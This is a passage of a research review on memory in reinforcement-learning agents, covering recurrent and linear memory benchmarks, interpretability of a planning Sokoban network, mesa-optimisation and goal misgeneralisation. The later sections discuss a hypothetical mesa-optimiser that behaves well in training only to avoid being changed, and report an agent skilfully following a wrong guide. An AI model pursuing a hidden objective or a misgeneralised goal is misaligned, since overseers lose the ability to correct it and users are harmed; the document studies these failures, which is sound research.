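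In a test like the T-maze, the agent received a one-bit cue and had to report it after a delay. The trained LRU succeeded every time at delays of up to 512 steps, and the frozen LRU at up to 256. The GRU reached 128 steps whether trained or frozen. The table shows average scores on three other groups of tasks.

| Tasks | LRU, trained | LRU, frozen | GRU, trained | GRU, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
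| 18 puzzle and control tasks | 0.458 | 0.464 | 0.44 | 0.386 |
| 7 robot tasks with positions or velocities hidden | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| 4 games played from images | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

The frozen LRU's lead on the image games may be luck, since it comes from only five training runs per game. But in every group, the frozen networks scored at least 88% as high as the trained networks. Training the mixer layers raised the frozen LRU's score on the first group from 0.392 to 0.464, so some of the learning that usually happens in the memory can happen in the mixer layers instead.

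Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents whose recurrent networks were frozen at random weights failed at several counting tasks. Counting requires the memory to add one at the right moments, and random weights are unlikely to do that.

The result also affects how we should interpret probes. If an untrained network retains recent observations, a probe may detect information in a trained network's hidden state that the network did not learn to store. Running the same probe on an untrained copy would reveal this. Lambrechts and colleagues' evidence is stronger than a single probe result because they tracked how the information changed during training.

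### Replacing an old fact with a new one

Most memory tests require an agent to retain one fact. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether the agent can replace that fact with a new one. Its Endless T-Maze is a series of connected T-mazes. Each corridor starts with a new sign that makes the previous one useless, and the agent succeeds only if it takes every turn correctly.

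They compared an LSTM with three newer designs. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) keeps traces of the past that fade at set rates. Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) stores a grid of numbers and learns which to strengthen or weaken. GTrXL is a transformer with added gates. The table gives success rates in corridors of up to ten steps, averaged over ten training runs.

| Corridors | Length of each | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
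|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 steps | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 to 10 steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1 to 10 steps | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Across all their experiments, the researchers rank the LSTM first, followed by FFM, SHM, GTrXL and the agent without memory. They attribute the LSTM's success to its forget gate, which can erase the old sign when a new one appears. FFM's results support this. It handled a single corridor of any length but failed completely when it had to pass several corridors of varying length, where no fixed rate of fading works. In a further test, a plain recurrent network without gates succeeded in only some settings, a GRU did better, and the LSTM coped best with changes in corridor length.

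The transformer's failure with ten corridors is weak evidence about its ability to replace old facts, because it did no better than guessing with just one. The researchers suspect that the rare rewards made its training unstable. In an easy version of another task, Color-Cubes, the agent had to find one coloured cube and received more frequent feedback. The transformer always succeeded in this version, while the LSTM succeeded 52% of the time.

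Every agent scored zero on the harder versions of Color-Cubes, which have three cubes on a five-by-five grid. The cubes that the agent isn't currently looking for sometimes jump to new positions, so it has to keep some facts and update others. Shchendrigin and colleagues didn't test an agent that could see everything, so the agents could have scored zero because the task was hard to learn as well as because they lacked suitable memory. They also didn't test frozen networks. The Endless T-Maze would be a good place to look for a benefit from training the memory, since random gates are unlikely to open exactly when a new sign appears.

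Training data can determine whether gates learn to stay open. *The RNN Homunculus* (van Gemert, 2026) studied gated networks on sequence classification, without reinforcement learning. The networks struggled when every training example required long memory, because the error signal faded before it could teach the gates to stay open. Adding examples with shorter gaps solved this, and these older designs then matched or exceeded newer ones such as Mamba and xLSTM. The Endless T-Maze shows a similar pattern. With five corridors, the LSTM succeeded 69% of the time when each corridor was ten steps long, and every time when the lengths varied from one to ten. The difference could be chance, since results varied widely between training runs.

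### Why a linear memory can be enough

An LRU is one of a family of linear recurrent networks, which have become popular in reinforcement learning. They update the hidden state by

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + \phi(x_t),$$

where $A$ is a matrix and $\phi$ can be any function of the new input. The old hidden state only ever gets multiplied by $A$ and added to something. This seems too simple, because the exact update of a belief state isn't linear. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* proves that in some environments it is sufficient.

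The proof uses the logarithm of the belief. Leaving out actions, the exact update becomes

$$\log b'(s') = \log O(s',o) + \log \sum_s T(s,s')\,b(s) + \text{constant}$$

The sum inside the logarithm makes the update nonlinear. But if every state leads with certainty to one next state, and no two states lead to the same one, the sum has only one term. The update then moves each old value to its new place and adds the evidence from the latest observation. A linear network can do this with one number per state. The result extends to environments with actions if the matrix $A$ can depend on the action.

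For example, a machine might have two states, A and B, and switch between them at every step, while a signal shows the correct state 90% of the time. The memory needs to hold only one number, the log-odds of state A, which is positive when A is more likely and negative when B is. Each switch reverses the sign of this number. The new signal then adds $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ if it shows A, or subtracts 2.2 if it shows B.

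| Step | Signal | Log-odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | A | 0 + 2.2 = 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 2 | B | −2.2 − 2.2 = −4.4 | 0.01 |
| 3 | A | 4.4 + 2.2 = 6.6 | 0.999 |
| 4 | A | −6.6 + 2.2 = −4.4 | 0.01 |

At step 4 the signal shows A, but the memory correctly treats it as a probable error.

The method breaks down if the machine sometimes fails to switch. After 20 signals that agreed, it would take 21 contrary ones to correct the memory. The paper's remedy is to multiply the memory by $1-\delta$ and the new evidence by $\delta$ at each step, so that the memory fades slightly. With $\delta = 0.1$, seven contrary signals are enough, however many earlier ones agreed.

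A second theorem covers this case. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how often the environment departs from its regular pattern. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the fading memory's error rate does too, provided that $\delta$ also shrinks, but more slowly than $\varepsilon$. With the best choice of $\delta$, the error is proportional to $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$, the same rate that the exact nonlinear update achieves. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, that an observer could eventually tell them apart by their signals, and that no single signal can rule out a state that keeps recurring.

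These conditions suit a T-maze better than a match against an unpredictable opponent. At the other extreme, if the machine switched with a probability of one half, no kind of memory would help. The theorems don't cover the cases between these extremes, and they prove only that a good linear memory exists, not that training will find it.

Results from RingWorld, the paper's small game, show that a useful memory can be hard to find. An agent moves around a ring of 12 positions and receives noisy signals from four beacons. The researchers gave one PPO agent the exact log-belief as its memory, and it learned slowly and erratically because the numbers kept drifting further below zero. When they converted the same numbers to probabilities, the agent earned the highest returns. A memory can therefore contain everything an agent needs in a form that is hard to learn from. An agent using a trained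 linear network with 256 numbers earned less than agents using the exact probabilities or the fading memory, both of which the researchers had built from the game's rules with 12 numbers.

### Rewards that change the ranking

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested whether the best type of memory depends on the reward. They trained agents with and without an exploration bonus, an extra reward for observations unlike those earlier in the same episode. There were three tasks:

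- In the hidden-path task, the agent has to find an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same.
- In the distant-cue task, the agent has to look for an object near the start and use it to choose a direction at a later junction. Guessing succeeds half the time.
- In the reversal task, the agent receives ten symbols and has to repeat them in reverse order.

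The table gives success rates averaged over ten training runs. RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2 are linear recurrent designs. The bonus made almost no difference to reversal, so the table shows only the reversal results without the bonus.

| Memory | Path, no bonus | Path, bonus | Cue, no bonus | Cue, bonus | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
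| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| None | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

On the distant-cue task without a bonus, Mamba-2 seemed the best choice and the LSTM a poor one. With the bonus, the LSTM came first and Mamba-2 last among the agents with memory. The LSTM could evidently store the cue, but without the bonus it had not learned to look for it. On the hidden-path task, the bonus mainly helped the linear designs. On the reversal task, the LSTM and GRU were far ahead.

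Changing the task reward had even larger effects. Rewarding agents for each step forward along the hidden path raised RetNet's success rate without the exploration bonus from 0.16 to 0.75. Subtracting 1/128 of a point for each step off the path instead reduced every agent's success rate to zero. The penalty didn't change the best possible policy, which never leaves the path, but the agents learned to avoid the penalty by staying on squares they knew were safe. Adding the exploration bonus returned most of the agents with memory to roughly their earlier success rates.

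These are small tasks, and Malegaonkar and colleagues used the same training settings for every type of memory, which may have suited some types better than others. Even so, an agent can score low on a memory benchmark because it never obtained the information, or because its reward discouraged it from looking for it.

### LSTMs, linear models and transformers compared

The main practical attraction of linear networks is speed. If each number in the hidden state follows $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + x_t$, two steps combine into one of the same form:

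$$h_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,h_0 + (a_2 x_1 + x_2)$$

A processor can combine many pairs of steps at once, then pairs of those pairs, and so cover 1,024 steps in ten rounds. This doesn't work for an LSTM, because each step passes the old hidden state through nonlinear functions. The advantage applies only to training, since an acting agent receives its observations one at a time.

| | LSTM and GRU | Linear recurrent | Transformer |
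|---|---|---|---|
| Training on $n$ steps | $n$ updates in sequence | About $\log_2 n$ rounds in parallel | In parallel, with about $n^2/2$ comparisons |
| Memory needed while acting | Fixed | Fixed | Grows with each step it keeps |
| Succeeded at | Endless T-Maze, reversal | One bit over 512 steps | Finding one coloured cube |
| Struggled with | Hidden path | Reversal | Endless T-Maze |

PufferAI uses a linear design called MinGRU by default and says it equals or beats an LSTM in every environment the company has tested, while running much faster. This is the company's claim about its own product, and the reversal results show that it won't hold for every linear design. But LSTMs were the fastest option in the 2025 comparison on five Atari games mentioned earlier. Many agents train on short sequences, such as the 16 steps OpenAI Five used, which leave little to compute in parallel. The difference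 in memory size is clearer. In the long Key-to-Door runs, the transformer with a full record needed several thousand times as much memory as the GRU.

A linear memory with fixed rates of fading also lets anyone checking the agent calculate how much of an old observation's direct effect on the hidden state remains. If the slowest-fading number keeps 99% of its value per step, less than 0.005% of that effect remains after 1,000 steps. The same calculation doesn't work for an LSTM, because its gates change the rate of fading during the episode. Even for a linear memory, the calculation leaves out effects that persist in the world, such as a door the agent has opened, and later layers could still amplify a faint trace.

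### Dividing the credit

Recurrence accounts for most of an agent's success on tasks that an otherwise similar agent without memory can't do, such as the delayed cue and the T-mazes. Training the memory matters for fewer tasks. It helps with counting and probably with erasing facts at the right moment, but it added little on most of Wang and colleagues' tasks. Nobody has published such comparisons for OpenAI Five or AlphaStar, so their victories are evidence that an agent with an LSTM can play at that level, but not that the LSTM produced the skill.

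In Craftax, knowledge from other training data can replace a great deal of practice. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports a run in which OpenAI's language model Astra, which had already learned from a vast amount of text, reached 51.4% of the maximum reward after 2,304 steps. That is shorter than one long episode of the game, and about nine million times fewer steps than Cornelisse's agent took to train. Astra used a separate memory system that stored its plan, landmarks and recent actions and gave it guidance for each floor. This was a single exploratory run, so the exact score means little.

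A fair test of Cornelisse's agent would compare three versions trained with the same reward and number of steps: one without memory, one with a frozen LSTM and one with a trained LSTM. The difference in performance between the first two would show how much carrying information forward helps, and any further gain from the third would show how much learning what to carry helps.

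## A Sokoban network that learned to plan

Comparing agents with and without a memory shows how much the memory helps, but not what it does. Researchers have worked out much of what it does in one small recurrent network, which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, by examining the network's hidden state and weights. Nobody programmed the network to plan, but its hidden state contains a plan that researchers can read many moves ahead and partly rewrite.

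### Boxes that can't be pulled

A Sokoban level is a grid of floor and walls with some boxes and an equal number of target squares. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it, provided the square behind the box is free. To solve the level, the player has to get every box onto a target. In this small example, B is the box, T the target and # a wall, and more walls surround the grid:

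```
.  .  .  .
.  B  .  .
.  .  #  .
.  .  #  T
```

Two pushes to the right and two pushes down solve the level. If the player starts with one push down, they can still undo it by walking round the box and pushing it back up. A second push down makes the level unsolvable, because the box is then against the bottom wall with another wall to its right, and the player can't pull it. A player who acts before checking the whole route can lose on the second push.

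Sokoban is fully observable (the player sees the entire board), so an agent doesn't need memory to know where things are. But memory can store the results of a calculation, which saves the agent from working out the solution again at every move.

### Three layers, run three times

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, tested whether a network without any planning machinery could learn to play well. They used convolutional LSTMs, whose hidden state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square. The gates work as in an ordinary LSTM, except that each square's update depends only on the 3×3 patch around it and uses the same weights everywhere on the board. The network stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times before each move:

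$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

Here $i_t$ is the processed image of the board, $s_t$ contains the hidden states of all three layers, and $f$ is one pass through the stack. Each move thus involves nine layers of computation in sequence. A few ordinary layers then turn the result into action probabilities and a value estimate.

The designers did not build in a world model or a procedure for comparing sequences of moves. They trained the network with a policy gradient, giving 10 points for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for every step. The training set contained 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10×10 grid that includes the outer walls.

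After a billion steps, the network solved 99% of new levels at the easiest of three difficulties. A ResNet, a deep network without memory, had about 26 times as many weights and solved 96%. A network of ordinary LSTMs, whose hidden state isn't laid out like the board, solved only 74%, so the advantage came from combining recurrence with a board-like layout.

The medium-difficulty levels provide better evidence about memory because Guez and colleagues chose new levels that a network without memory between steps had failed ten times. That network was a smaller version of the full one, with its hidden state cleared at every step, and it solved about 95% of the easy levels. The full network, trained on medium levels, solved 91.5% of them. It also did more computation per move, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

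Guez and colleagues also tested whether extra computing time helped. They made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, so the network processed the same image repeatedly. It then solved about 5% more of the medium levels, while an ordinary LSTM didn't improve. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) retrained the network for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and measured a gain of 4.7 percentage points from six extra steps. The original network had about 2.04 million weights and the retrained one 1.29 million, of which roughly 0.8 million are in the final layers that choose the action.

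### Reading the plan and changing it

A network that had learned many rules of thumb might also benefit from more time, so these results don't prove that it plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for three kinds of evidence of planning inside their own trained copy: whether the hidden state contains information about future moves, whether that information develops as a plan would, and whether changing it changes what the agent does.

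For the first test, the researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the next box to leave it would go up, down, left or right, or whether no box would leave it. A probe gives each answer $k$ the score $w_k \cdot g$, where $g$ is the list of 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights. The probe has only 160 weights, so it can hardly solve the puzzle itself. The researchers also trained probes on the board instead of the hidden state, and these did far worse. The OpenAI Five studies did not include such a comparison.

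When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few steps, the routes grew from both ends, and longer routes that worked replaced some that led nowhere. In 1,000 levels where the agent stood still for the first five steps, the predictions became steadily more accurate during those steps.

For the third test, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights to the hidden state at chosen squares:

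$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent then pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% after random changes of similar size. In another 200 levels, they redirected the agent's own walking route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random changes. These figures are for the third layer, where the targeted changes worked best.

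Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on the hardest standard levels, which an agent can't solve by placing each box as soon as possible. Their probe predicted box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. To change the plan, they made the smallest edit to the hidden state $h$ that raised the probe's score for the desired direction to a set level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

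The vector $p$ contains the probe's weights for that direction. If the score is already high enough, nothing changes.

These edits redirected the box in 49.3% of cases on average. Many failures occurred when the new direction would have trapped the box, so the researchers also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. This raised the figure to 82.5%. Edits to the agent's walking route succeeded in only 7.1% of cases on average and 20.7% at best, far below the 98.8% on Bush and colleagues' purpose-built levels. On hard levels, the plan for the boxes evidently matters most, and the agent's steps largely follow from it.

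The two studies together show that the network has a plan and acts on it. But controlling an agent by imposing plans on it would be laborious. When Taufeeque and colleagues imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The agent sometimes walks in a small circle and returns to the same square without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this "pacing" gives the network time to improve its plan before it makes a push that it can't undo. Without some benefit, training should have removed the pacing, because the agent loses 0.1 points for every step.

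There were 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, and most began in the first five steps. Plans were worse than usual when a cycle began. On hard levels, the probe's accuracy score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes. Plans improved by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points at other times.

Two interventions support the explanation. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often these networks stood still instead of walking in circles. Some cycles are probably accidental, but there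 is strong evidence that most provide computing time.

The network solved some levels only with extra time. Without it, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels. It gets a reward immediately for placing a box, but blocking the level reduces its reward only later. Pacing gives the network time to plan far enough ahead to avoid some of these mistakes.

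### Path channels

Probes show that the network has a plan but not how it makes one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the retrained network's hidden state directly. The network has three layers with 32 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every square on the board. They inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that they call path channels, most of which represent a direction of movement. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

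The weights between these channels build the plan. Let $R(x,y)$ be the activation for pushing a box right from column $x$ and row $y$, and let $L$, $U$ and $D$ be the activations for left, up and down. A simplified version of the update is

$$R'(x,y) \approx w\,R(x-1,y) + w\,R(x+1,y) + e(x,y) - v\,[L(x,y) + U(x,y) + D(x,y)]$$

The first term extends a route forwards. If a box will move right from the previous square, it will arrive at this square and can continue. The second term extends a route backwards from the target in the same way. The term $e$ comes from the board and is positive near boxes and targets, and negative at walls. The last term lets a slightly stronger direction at a square soon suppress the others. The real network also has weaker connections that let a route turn a corner.

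In the small level from earlier, the process would look roughly like this:

```
Start          Extend         Prune

.  .  .  .     .  .  .  .     .  .  .  .
.  B  →  .     .  B  →  ↓     .  B  →  ↓
.  ↓  #  ↓     .  ↓  #  ↓     .  .  #  ↓
.  .  #  T     .  x  #  T     .  .  #  T
```

At the start, one route leads right from the box, another leads down, and a third grows backwards from the target. The route to the right then meets the one from the target, while the downward route reaches a dead end, marked x. The walls there produce negative activation, which spreads back along the downward route through the same weights that extend routes and erases it, leaving the route to the right.

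Taufeeque and colleagues tested this pruning on a larger level by changing the negative numbers at certain walls to positive ones. The network then planned a route straight through the wall. To test the competition between directions, they removed the weights that let two directions suppress each other. Two equally good routes then stayed active, when normally only one would have.

Some channels hold moves that are more than about ten steps away. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the later push in one of these long-term channels and transfers it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed. Another four channels hold only the agent's next action. When the researchers changed these, the agent took the action they chose in 99.7% of cases.

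### Erasing the plan and stretching it

To measure how much the network relies on its stored plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute these channels from the current board and its other channels. The solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%. Because there are more than 37 path channels, they also erased a random 37 of them, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

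This is unusually direct evidence of what recurrent memory contributes to an agent's skill. It may overstate how much memory the task requires, because a network trained without a stored plan could have learned to perform better without one.

The LSTM's memory cells, which were essential in the T-maze, matter less here. Replacing the cells' contents with their average at the start of every move lowered the solve rate by 21%, and replacing the forget gates' values in the same way lowered it by less than 3%. Replacing the hidden state $h$ this way stopped the network from solving any level. The network seems to keep its plan mainly by rewriting it at every pass rather than storing it unchanged in a cell.

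Knowing how the plan grows helped the researchers explain and partly fix a failure on larger boards. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but its recurrent layers can process a board of any size. Its final layers can't, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe that reads off the next action. This version solved zig-zag corridors on boards up to 15×15 and failed on all larger ones. It also failed on a 40×40 level whose 20×20 version it could solve. The activations faded with distance, so a route could extend only 10 to 15 squares.

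Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 made the routes last longer. Without further training, the network then solved the 40×40 level and zig-zag corridors up to 25×25. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but according to its detailed account, the plan got stuck in a loop at 1.4 and the other activations became chaotic. The repair therefore works only within narrow limits, but it shows that the researchers had correctly identified the problem.

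### Does the network have an objective of its own?

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask what happens if training produces a network that is itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimiser even though it keeps water in, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

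Training is an optimiser under this definition, because it searches for weights that earn more reward. If the trained network is also an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. Designers choose the reward but not the mesa-objective. Training selects networks by their behaviour, so it can't distinguish between two objectives that lead to the same behaviour on every training level.

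Their example is an agent that earns reward for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to aim for doors or for red things. If a later maze has blue doors and other red objects, an agent that learned to aim for red things will skilfully navigate to the wrong place. This would be a case of goal misgeneralisation, which the next section examines in a real agent.

Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might favour an inner search. Suppose training can supply a total amount of optimisation $P$, which it can spend on tuning the network for $N$ different situations or on building a general search procedure. A procedure that contributes $x$ in each situation costs $f(x)$ to build, so the total for each situation is

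$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

For example, let $P$ be 1,000,000, and suppose building a procedure that contributes 10 to each situation uses up 500,000. With 100 situations, tuning alone provides 10,000 for each, while building the procedure provides 5,010. With 900,000 situations, the figures are about 1.1 and 10.6. The model makes the strong assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy. They add that memory makes inner search more likely, because a recurrent network can continue a calculation from one step to the next.

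The Sokoban network is a good test case because it had a recurrent memory and trained on 900,000 varied levels. Researchers disagree about the result, and one group has published both views.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They defined search as producing several plans, estimating how good each one is and choosing the best. They couldn't find a value for each plan in the hidden state. The thinking time a level needed also didn't match the work done by A*, a standard search algorithm. On this view, the network uses rules of thumb to improve one plan until the plan works.

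In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that the network is a mesa-optimiser. The path channels hold rival routes at the same time, and the network selects the strongest. The researchers compare the activations to a value function because targets make a route stronger, obstacles make it weaker, and both effects spread along the route.

One of their experiments counts against this comparison. They gave a box two routes, of 13 and 7 squares, and set the hidden state so that each route was two squares short of complete. The network chose the longer one, although every extra step reduces the reward. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. The choice between routes therefore depends on how soon and how strongly a route connects, not on the reward it would bring. In normal play, short routes tend to connect first, so the network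 usually picks them anyway.

There is strong evidence that the network forms a plan that influences its actions, and rival routes clearly compete. But there is no clear evidence that the network scores each route against an objective and compares the scores, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. The network does search under a looser definition, which requires only a process that builds routes and discards bad ones.

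There is also no evidence that the network has a separate goal. It pushes boxes onto targets, as its training rewarded, and its preference for routes that connect early looks more like a shortcut in the calculation than a different aim. However, the published tests mostly changed the size of the levels, the number of boxes and the walls. These changes would not distinguish the rewarded goal from another that produces the same behavior in training, so a different goal could have gone unnoticed.

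Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a mesa-optimiser that behaves well in training only to avoid being changed. To do this, it would need an objective that extends beyond the current round of training, some model of how training selects it, and an expectation that the selection will end. Nothing suggests that the Sokoban network has any of these.

### How far the explanation reaches

This network is unusually easy to interpret because it is small and its hidden state has the same layout as the board, apart from shifts of up to two squares. Researchers could therefore look for a box's next move near the box's position in the hidden state. They have no such map for a robot's memory or a language model's hidden reasoning.

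The explanation is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. They can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can make the network choose a different plan for no apparent reason. Such cases limit how well anyone can predict what the agent will do, even when they can see its plan.

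The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting weights and found path channels and the weights that extend routes in all of them, so the mechanism is not an accident of one training run. However, all five networks have the same design and play the same game. Both research groups also found evidence of a plan in a ResNet, which keeps no information from one move to the next. Recurrence is therefore not necessary for planning in Sokoban, although it lets a network continue its earlier plan.

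Much of this work required people to examine channels one at a time, which would be impractical for a large network. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether AI systems could do it instead. They gave a team of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms plans and how these guide its behaviour. The agents had no access to the internet or to Bush and colleagues' results. Over three runs, they rediscovered an average of 75.8% of the main findings. They were good at finding information with probes but weaker at changing the network's behaviour through interventions, and they missed that the network plans from both ends.

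## An imitating agent that followed the wrong leader

The Sokoban network showed no sign of a wrong goal, but a recurrent agent that DeepMind trained in 2022 did. The agent had learned to find its way by copying an expert, and it kept copying when researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always went the wrong way.

### Spheres in an unknown order

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team, describes an agent that moves through a simulated landscape with obstacles and has to visit several coloured spheres in a repeating order. The order changes from episode to episode, and the agent doesn't observe it. The first sphere it enters always earns 1 point. After that, it gains a point for each correct sphere and loses one for each wrong sphere. The agent receives these rewards as an input.

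There are $(n-1)!$ ways to arrange $n$ spheres in a cycle, and the game accepts one cycle in either direction. The chance of guessing a correct order is therefore

$$\frac{2}{(n-1)!},$$

which is 1/3 for four spheres, 1/12 for five and 1/60 for six. An agent that can watch someone who knows the order doesn't have to guess. The training method had five ingredients:

- an LSTM with 512 units, trained by sending errors back through 800 steps (OpenAI Five used 16)
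- a scripted bot, the expert, that visited the spheres in a correct order
- random disappearances of the expert during an episode, which forced the agent to remember the route
- an extra training objective, the attention loss, which taught the network to predict where the expert was
- automatic domain randomisation, as in OpenAI's robot hand, applied mainly to the landscapes.

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the later journal version, tested the effect of removing each ingredient. The score fell to zero when they replaced the LSTM with a memoryless network of the same size, and also when they removed the attention loss. An agent trained without an expert learned to avoid the spheres altogether, and one whose expert never disappeared learned to follow but not to remember. Memory was essential for this task. But the memoryless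 agent trained with an expert that came and went, so the comparison doesn't show whether it could have learned to follow one that always stayed.

### Following, remembering and experimenting

To measure how much an agent learns from the expert, the researchers compare its scores when the expert stays for the whole episode ($A_{\text{full}}$), leaves halfway ($A_{\text{half}}$) or never appears ($A_{\text{solo}}$). They divide by the expert's own score, $E$:

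$$CT = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

An agent that follows the expert perfectly but forgets everything when the expert leaves scores 0.75. One that also remembers scores 1, and one that ignores the expert scores 0.

In a simple world with four spheres and no domain randomisation, the measure rose to 0.75 during training and then approached 1. It then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to try out different orders of spheres by itself and no longer needed help. Domain randomisation prevented this last stage by making the tasks harder whenever the agent began to cope with them, so the final agent still depended on the expert.

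The agent remembered routes well. In one test, the expert was present for the first 900 steps and then left for good. The agent kept scoring well for several further periods of 900 steps, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. It could also learn a route from a human player. In 1,000 trials where either direction round the cycle would have earned the same reward, every cycle the agent completed went in the direction it had been shown. With six spheres and a complicated route, it could still follow the expert perfectly but no longer remembered the route reliably.

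Bhoopchand and colleagues also used a probe to find an LSTM unit whose activity indicated whether the expert was present. They found another that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, correct or not. These units make part of the memory readable, but neither indicates whether the agent represents the expert as reliable.

### The anti-expert

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) paired the agent with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They used worlds with five spheres and repeated the test with 100 random seeds. The agent followed the anti-expert from sphere to sphere and collected one penalty after another.

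An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a score of 0 or 1. Following the anti-expert led to a clearly negative score, because the first sphere earns 1 point and every later one loses a point. An agent that follows the anti-expert to $k$ spheres therefore scores $1 - (k-1) = 2 - k$, which is −8 after ten spheres. A better agent would have followed the anti-expert to the second sphere, noticed the penalty and started looking for the right order itself.

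The DeepMind team that built the agent had already observed similar behaviour. When a bot switched from a correct route to a wrong one after 900 steps, the agent kept following it. After another bot showed a wrong route and disappeared, the agent repeated that route on its own.

The penalties may have had so little effect because training gave DeepMind's agent no reason to doubt a guide. Domain randomisation varied the expert's speed and how often it disappeared, but the expert always knew the right order. Suppose instead that an agent starts out believing there is a 1% chance that its guide is bad. A bad guide always leads to wrong spheres, whereas an agent following a good guide enters a wrong one 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one penalty raises the probability of a bad guide to 17%, two in a row to 80%, and three to 99%. But if the agent starts with a probability of exactly zero, no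 number of penalties will change it. DeepMind's agent doesn't necessarily calculate anything like this.

### Competence in the wrong direction

Shah and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. They say it occurs when a system in a new situation still has the abilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal. They count an ability as present if a little extra training would bring it out.

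To contrast this with plain incompetence, the researchers turned the agent's observations upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. That is also a failure to generalise, but a fairly harmless one, since a stuck agent enters few wrong spheres. When it followed the anti-expert, the agent still steered skilfully around obstacles, and this skill made its score so low.

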